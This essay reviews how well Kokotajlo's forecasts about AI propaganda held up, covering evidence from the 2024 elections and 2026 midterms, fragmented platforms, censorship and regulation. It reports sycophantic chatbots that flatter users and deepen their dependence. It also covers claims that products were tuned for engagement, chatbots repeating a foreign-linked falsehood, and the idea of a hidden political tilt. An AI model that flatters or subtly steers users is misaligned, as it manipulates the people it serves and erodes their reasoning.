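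The best-known assessment afterwards, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024), found that half of its cases, drawn from elections around the world, had no deceptive purpose. Some campaigns had used AI for translation, for example. The deceptive ones mostly resembled fakes that people could have made cheaply without AI. This is good evidence that AI hadn't transformed political deception by 2024, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general, since a collection of known deepfakes leaves out ordinary text and anything that nobody recognised as AI.

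American campaigns used far more AI in the November 2026 midterms than in the 2024 elections. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". The project thought its count was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

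Because campaigns pay for viewers, their spending on adverts made with AI is a rough measure of reach, but it doesn't measure what difference AI made to the adverts. Campaigns would have bought much of that airtime anyway and filled it with actors and stock footage.

Voters' own reports don't settle the question either. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports the results of a poll. The first version of the story, published the same day, gave the headline figure as 40%. People can only report being fooled if they have since found out, so the figure leaves out anyone still fooled. It may also include people who now wrongly suspect a genuine advert. Being fooled about whether a video is real is also different from changing one's vote.

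In mid-October, people familiar with US intelligence described Russia as the most aggressive foreign power active online around the midterms. But it was unclear whether anyone was targeting the vote with the large AI-planned campaigns seen elsewhere (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*).

One incident in Texas suggests that chatbots give propagandists a new way to spread their claims. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked to Russia. A propagandist who can get a claim into a chatbot's answers doesn't need followers, and readers get the claim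 from a source they chose to consult. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) had already warned that chatbots sometimes link to websites belonging to foreign information operations.

How much this matters depends on how many voters ask chatbots about politics. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Xinhua reported, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. Many people evidently read these summaries because search engines put them at the top of the page.

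Political groups have begun to pay attention to what language models tell people about candidates. The progressive group Run for Something launched a platform that tracks these answers and recommends ways to change them, and a conservative centre has studied which sources the models cite. The answers are an obvious target for persuasion, but the evidence so far is again only of attempts to influence them.

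### Everyday chatbots

Most chatbot conversations don't involve a propagandist, but they could still affect how well people reason. By 2026, observers disagreed about whether the effect was for better or worse.

Flattery is the clearest worry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right, and they trusted that model more. If flattery has the same effect on political opinions, chatbots would make ideologies stickier in the way Clarke suggested, without recruiting anyone. But the participants discussed personal conflicts rather than ideology, and nobody has shown that ordinary chatbot use hardens political views across a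 population.

Commercial pressure could make flattery worse. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that someone at OpenAI believed its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. This account is second-hand, but it fits his 2020 forecast that companies would tune chatbots for engagement. There is much less evidence that companies then retrain them to promote an ideology.

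Chatbots seem to lean politically. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of them, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured perceptions, and an answer can seem slanted because the facts favour one side. Still, if hundreds of millions of people use a few similar models, even a slight lean could reach more people than any propaganda campaign.

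Collier drew the more comforting conclusion from the models' similarity that it is difficult to make a capable chatbot spread propaganda, and that most users get answers close to mainstream educated opinion. Even Chinese models give much the same answers as American ones on many controversial questions, apparently because developers train them all on texts they regard as high quality. Attempts to make Grok more partisan had only limited success.

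Kokotajlo thought this quite plausible but objected that Collier was looking in the wrong place. He argued that a company that wanted to influence elections would add "a very slight tilt" to its chatbot rather than make it rant, and that the evidence would be in what happened to users over many conversations. He didn't believe companies were doing this, partly because no whistleblower had come forward. To train a chatbot for influence, they would also have to measure whether each user was being influenced, which he called a substantial technical problem. His 2020 post, by contrast, expected language models to make commitment to a cause fairly easy to measure.

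The best evidence for optimism comes from fact-checking. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on common election falsehoods such as rigged voting machines. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back. This finding and the experiments in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs suggest that someone who asks a chatbot about a well-known falsehood will probably come away better informed.

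The same chatbots did badly with new fakes. Most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. This helps explain the Talarico case. A model can draw on thousands of articles debunking the myth about voting machines, but on the first day of a new rumour it may find little besides the rumour itself. Chatbots may therefore improve public knowledge of old controversies while helping to spread new falsehoods, which matter most in the last days of a campaign.

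Whether chatbots help overall also depends on what they replace. A chatbot that sometimes gets things wrong is a poor substitute for an election office's website but might be better than a stranger's social media post. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how often people ask chatbots and where they would otherwise have looked. Chatbot use has grown faster than trust in chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that about two-thirds of US adults in 2024 had little or no confidence that AI tools gave reliable and factual information.

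### Has public reasoning got worse?

The polling company Gallup has one of the longest-running measures of trust in news. It asks Americans whether they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust was 72% in 1976, 40% in 2020 and 28% in 2025. Trust had already fallen to 34% by September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So although the decline since 2020 looks like the deterioration Kokotajlo predicted, half of it came too early for chatbots to have caused it.

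The pattern is different abroad. In the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, average trust in news was 40% in both 2023 and 2025. Chatbots spread around the world in those years. If they were destroying trust wherever people used them, the average should have fallen.

Americans also trust official information less than they did a few years ago. Majorities have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment, according to PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026). But trust is a poor measure of how well people reason. People who stop trusting an unreliable source are reasoning better, and a poll can't separate them from people who stop trusting a reliable one.

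Belief in conspiracy theories is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues (2022) compared repeated polls on dozens of theories, some going back decades, and found no systematic increase. Their data ends before ChatGPT, so it can't test the forecast. But it shows no sign, at least on this measure, of the decade of decline that Kokotajlo asserted in 2020 without measuring it.

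Even a perfect data series on trust couldn't isolate the effect of AI, because chatbots became available to almost everyone at about the same time, leaving no comparable population without them. Over the same period, Americans lived through a pandemic, two changes of president and a war with Iran, and X changed its owner and its rules. Any of these could have moved trust by several points.

### Who would know?

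The people producing AI propaganda are best placed to measure its effect, but Kokotajlo told Collier that those who run bot farms and track their results "are not publishing papers about it". Collier added that the platforms probably have data too, but X wasn't sharing its own and had probably fired the team that would have collected it.

Outsiders depend on mistakes and leaks to learn about influence operations. OpenAI can study only the operators who use its products, and the Chinese campaign shows how much can happen on other models. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that researchers learned from leaked internal documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used AI for influence work in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The published cases also aren't a random sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) deliberately presents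 the most notable cases, which are probably more sophisticated than the average operation. The published cases also leave out any operation good enough to avoid getting caught.

Official monitoring has weakened at the same time. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described declining cooperation between the US government and its state and industry partners before the midterms. Fewer reports of foreign influence could therefore be due to weaker monitoring alone.

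Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of American Twitter users with records of what appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's propaganda campaign and changes in attitudes or voting. They also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The study is a reason not to assume that a big operation has a big effect, but it was published more than six years after the election and concerned propaganda written by humans.

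A lack of observed effects is evidence against an effect only if someone would have seen it. If AI had moved American opinion by ten points in a year, pollsters would almost certainly have noticed a sudden change, even if they couldn't explain it. But an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, too large to reliably detect the 0.19-point shift estimated from the experiments. Reducing the margin to 0.19 points would take a random sample of roughly 266,000 people, and pollsters still couldn't tell whether AI was the cause.

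## How the forecast compares with "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's 2020 post gave few dates and no way to measure the decline it predicted, so hardly any poll result could contradict it. *What 2026 looks like*, which he recommended to niplav instead, is a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026 that he published on LessWrong in August 2021. It contains many more checkable claims.

### The scenario

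Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop on vignettes, detailed accounts of how the future of AI might go. He wrote a history of 2022, then the most realistic 2023 he could, assuming his 2022 had happened, and so on. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and working backwards, as most storytellers do. Working this way, he kept having to ask what would really happen next. Several times he could think of only an implausible answer, and he moved on.

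Kokotajlo originally added "Daniel's median future" to the title of "What 2026 looks like", but he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So it makes sense to check the claims one at a time. The milder 2020 forecast could still be right even if most of these claims were wrong.

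AI persuasion becomes a serious problem in the scenario's 2024. Russia and other states use language models to produce far more propaganda, and AI-run astroturfing (fake grassroots support) boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Political campaigns train models on polling data about which content moves people towards a chosen opinion. Platforms use neural networks to scan posts for hate speech and a growing list of other things. They also train their feeds to make each user less likely to write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. Chatbots used to change the subject when politics came up, but developers now reward them partly for giving the user "better views".

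By 2026 in the scenario, people remember 2021 as "the golden days". Various countries have passed rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are patchy and officials often enforce them poorly. A few enormous filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet views like their own, are replacing the many small ones. The internet has four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. Western governments are gridlocked because their politicians come from the same environment, and people call it a miracle that the US isn't in a civil war.

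This is much worse than the decline Kokotajlo had predicted nine months earlier, which was "not a massive one". The format may explain part of the difference, since a slight worsening of public reasoning is hard to show in a story. But he presented the scenario as the most plausible future he could describe in that much detail, so it's fair to judge him by it.

### Campaigns and astroturfing

The claim about campaigns came surprisingly close. In October 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Future Forward, the main outside spending group supporting Kamala Harris, tested adverts on samples of voters to measure how much each one moved them. Kokotajlo had predicted something very similar, including the candidate, although Harris lost. But he also expected campaigns to use AI, and nobody has shown that a campaign used such results to train a model that writes or selects its messages. Hackenburg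 and colleagues did roughly this in their 2025 experiments, and it added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. A campaign could therefore do the same, but it might gain less than Kokotajlo feared.

In making the astroturfing claim, Kokotajlo wrote that most of America gets its news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. The AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, because many people over 40 rely on television, radio and print, and he added her correction to the text. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a broader version of her point, arguing that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news however widespread AI becomes, so AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them. This is also a prediction, but it fits the fact that most influence operations have struggled to find an audience.

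### Separate internets

In the scenario, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network, news and payments. Kokotajlo expected only a few big blocs because he thought the best AI models would be expensive. Small companies would rent Google's models and accept the censorship and propaganda that came with them. A movement that built its own would have buggy software, years behind the best.

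Early on, a reader objected that splitting up the internet seemed like a longer-term change, and Kokotajlo agreed that a complete right-wing set of services by about 2024 was probably "too bold". But in early 2022 he found an example of the trend. GoFundMe had frozen donations to a protest by Canadian truckers, and their supporters switched to GiveSendGo, a Christian alternative.

Since then Donald Trump has launched Truth Social, Elon Musk has bought Twitter and renamed it X, and many left-leaning users have moved to Bluesky. So services with a clear political identity exist, but most people don't confine themselves to them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 84% of US adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook, compared with 21% for X, 4% for Bluesky and 3% for Truth Social. Kokotajlo told Collier that he would have claimed success if the division between X and Bluesky had gone further.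 He counts the many left-wing users still on X as evidence against his prediction.

Truth Social also shows what was wrong with the argument from cost. In August 2025 it added an AI search tool supplied by Perplexity, a mainstream AI company. Kokotajlo expected small platforms to rent models like this. But journalists soon found that the tool's answers contradicted Trump, so renting had brought mainstream answers onto a partisan site. Movements that want their own model can also download a free one, such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and adapt it, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

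The other two territories, China's and Russia's, are closer to what happened. China's internet was already separate in 2021, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after invading Ukraine in 2022, and in 2025 it required phone sellers to preinstall Max, a state-backed messaging app. But governments created these divisions with laws and ordinary blocking, whereas in the scenario AI played a large part. Collier made a similar criticism of the Western half of the prediction. Kokotajlo had expected AI to make the internet so personalised and easy to censor that people would sort themselves into camps. He conceded that the new platforms "didn't need the technological push".

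The gridlock prediction is nearly impossible to score because gridlock in Washington was predictable without considering AI. The US government shut down for 43 days in 2025, which fits the scenario, but it had also shut down for 35 days in 2018–19, before the scenario was written.

### Censorship

Platforms already used AI to moderate posts when Kokotajlo wrote the scenario. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed in late 2020, its software found about 97% before any user complained. He predicted that AI moderation would spread to more subjects and become subtler.

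The largest American platforms instead became more permissive. Musk restored many banned accounts, and in January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and said it would focus its automated filters on illegal content and serious violations. A feed that steers people away from hateful posts is technically possible, since researchers have run experiments in which they reranked feeds to reduce hostility. But there is no good evidence that any platform has built one to change what its users say.

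Kokotajlo had already decided that he was "mostly wrong" about the pace of censorship, in a comment from March 2023 or later. A magazine article had quoted an official at the US National Science Foundation as saying that the agency was exploring uses for ChatGPT, and from this he inferred that censors probably hadn't adopted earlier language models either. His conclusion about the pace of censorship has held up better than this inference, which was shaky. A science agency's plans are weak evidence of what social media companies do, and Facebook was already using language models to detect hate speech in 2020.

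China fits the scenario more closely. Since August 2023, its rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers there must control what their chatbots say about politics.

### Regulation

Kokotajlo's prediction of patchy regulation was one of the scenario's best. He imagined rules that might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or Facebook but not the *New York Times*. In February 2024 the US communications regulator ruled that callers need consent before using AI-generated voices in robocalls. That September the federal election regulator declined to make new rules for AI in campaign adverts. By 2025 more than half the states had passed laws on election deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech. A deceptive video that is illegal in one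 state might therefore be protected speech in another.

Most of these rules deal with fakes or people who hide their use of AI. The scenario's more advanced propaganda needn't involve either. A propagandist could study how an audience reacts and select whatever moves it in the desired direction, and every item could be genuine. Kokotajlo made much the same point to a reader who suggested training an AI to recognise propaganda by showing it arguments for true and false claims. A "made with AI" label wouldn't help much either.

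The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But a regulator would find it very hard to prove this about a feed with a slight political tilt.

### The four predictions from the 2020 Review

In December 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that he thought the four predictions in niplav's review were reasonable, but suggested allowing about five years for them, a period that is now ending.

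The first was that more than 100 million people in the US and EU would use chatbots regularly, for example more than once a week. This has almost certainly come true. The US and EU have nearly 800 million inhabitants, so only about one in eight would need to be regular users, and by October 2025 ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users worldwide. Kokotajlo told Collier that the number of people using chatbots was "already billions". That may be too high, but in his scenario he predicted only hundreds of millions by 2026. Yet four months after publishing the scenario, he had told niplav that chatbots might never become a big deal. He may have meant as persuasion tools, since that was the subject of their exchange.

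niplav also predicted the discovery that a government had spent more than $1 billion on automating propaganda. No such discovery seems to have been made public, and Kokotajlo doubted that any single government would ever spend so much. The US State Department said in 2023 that China spends billions of dollars a year on manipulating information abroad, but that covers far more than automation. The Chinese operation that OpenAI uncovered had hundreds of staff. Even 1,000 employees at $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a twentieth of niplav's threshold. Because AI makes propaganda cheaper, a government could also automate a great deal of it without ever spending $1 billion.

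The third prediction was that online ideological conflicts would spill into the real world more often. niplav's example was the unrest after the 2020 US election, so the starting point was already high. Clear cases since then include the 2024 riots in England, which followed false online claims about who had killed three girls in Southport. Such cases are hard to count, but the US Capitol Police investigated about 9,600 threats and other worrying statements against Congress in 2021, 7,500 in 2022 and nearly 15,000 in 2025. This gives niplav some support, although better reporting could explain part of the increase and many of the threats may have had nothing to do with online disputes. The figures are also not evidence that AI was responsible.

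The last prediction was that the internet would break up into walled gardens, such as a Chinese internet, a "US Blue Internet" and a "US Red Internet". In 2021 niplav thought this was already becoming more true, but doubted that the American right had the technology to automate propaganda or wall itself off completely. That assessment still fits five years later. Small partisan platforms have multiplied, but nearly everyone still uses the big shared ones.

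The prediction about chatbot use came true, the one about fragmentation partly came true, the one about conflict is uncertain, and the one about spending seems to have failed. That is a decent record, but the one clear success is about how many people use chatbots, and it would have come true even if nobody had used them for propaganda.

### How others have graded the scenario

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, contains the most systematic assessment. The grader extracted anything in the sections on 2022 to 2024 that could count as a meaningful prediction, from "the hype is building" to the amount of computing power in the largest training run. The grader gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong. The means below are calculated from the grader's counts.

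| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The post's published totals are slightly different, at 8 partly right and 6 wrong, although its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. It reports a mean of 1.43. By either count, more than half the predictions were completely right, which is impressive for a story Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

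The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Kokotajlo's clearly wrong predictions all scored at least 3, meaning they were speculative. The grader compared his record with Isaac Asimov's predictions, which averaged 0.82 for correctness in an earlier study, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

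The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. Eli Lifland, a forecaster then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, commented on the scores but didn't check them all.

The high average is weak evidence for the persuasion claims, because the grader's impression was that specific technical predictions had done better than predictions about effects on society, and persuasion belongs mainly to the second group. The scenario scored lowest for 2024, the year its AI propaganda takes off. The grading stopped at that year, so it left out the giant filter bubbles, the four territories and the gridlocked governments, which are the claims that go furthest beyond the 2020 post.

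Scott Alexander was blunter in *Introducing AI 2027*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. He wrote that Kokotajlo had got "it all right" and listed the exceptions, including that a rise in AI-generated propaganda had "failed to materialize". Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027* and was promoting it, so he had every reason to be generous. But he gave no evidence for his claim about propaganda, and by late 2026 it looks too strong, because propagandists plainly do produce more with AI, even if few people see most of it.

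Alexander had already expressed scepticism about chatbot propaganda in an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a million extra anti-vaccine articles would change little, because people already have access to more than they could ever read, and their exposure is limited by media coverage and their own habits. He also expected a backlash against bots that pose as friends, and said he would never buy another can of Pepsi if he discovered that an online friend was a chatbot working for the company.

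His first argument has held up well. He was less convincing when he argued that people rarely change their minds on the big political debates, even under pressure from friends. Experiments have since shown that chatbots can shift opinions on political issues by around ten points in a few minutes, although most of the shift fades.

### Kokotajlo's changes of mind

Kokotajlo first revised his view in the weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda than when he wrote the scenario, but didn't know why and wondered whether he was just in a more optimistic mood. He thought it was too early to tell whether events were departing from the scenario. ChatGPT's reception had also restored his confidence in relying so much on chatbots in the scenario's plot.

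Two of his later updates had clearer reasons. He learned, apparently from the study by Eady and colleagues, that Russia's online propaganda had mattered somewhat less in 2016 than he had thought. In October 2023 he also changed his mind about how freely chatbots would discuss politics, philosophy and their own feelings. He had expected competition to loosen companies' restrictions, but he now reasoned that a handful of companies would control the best models and could all keep them bland, while less restricted models would be smaller and worse. He later wondered whether his original prediction had been right, given Anthropic's published constitution for its models and xAI's attempts to make Grok less restrained.

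When the LessWrong grading came out in February 2025, Kokotajlo admitted that the Mormon internet "totally didn't happen" but joked that Truth Social and Musk's purchase of Twitter might mean things were "basically on track". A year later he told Collier, "I basically missed this." He said AI propaganda had happened, but on a smaller scale than he had feared.

He was less sure why. He usually says that governments, companies and political parties were slower than he expected to use the technology for bad purposes, but he told Collier that this might not be true. He also suggested that politics had changed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him openly left-wing and willing to influence debate through moderation. He assumed that they would hand this work to AI and that their opponents would leave to build alternatives. Instead, such moderation fell out of favor and some companies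 began to support Trump. If that is right, he mistook the politics of the time for a lasting trend, and his error had little to do with what AI can do.

A reader who returned to the scenario in 2025 thought its warnings about propaganda still held, because the information environment kept feeling "warped by AI-assisted persuasion". That feeling is weak evidence, but Kokotajlo told Collier that he has "huge error bars", and that the effect of AI persuasion could be negligible or exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising.

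He gave an example of how an effect could stay hidden. When he wants to know what people think about something, he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter and assumes they represent the public, although he knows that bots could easily fool him. Bots could do this without persuading anybody of an opinion, just by making it look popular, and most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure that.

This uncertainty can reasonably apply to how much online content is fake and how much it influences people, but not to the rest of what the scenario describes for 2026. If most Americans had confined themselves to a left-wing or a right-wing internet, surveys of which sites they use would show it, but Pew's survey found that most of them use YouTube and Facebook.
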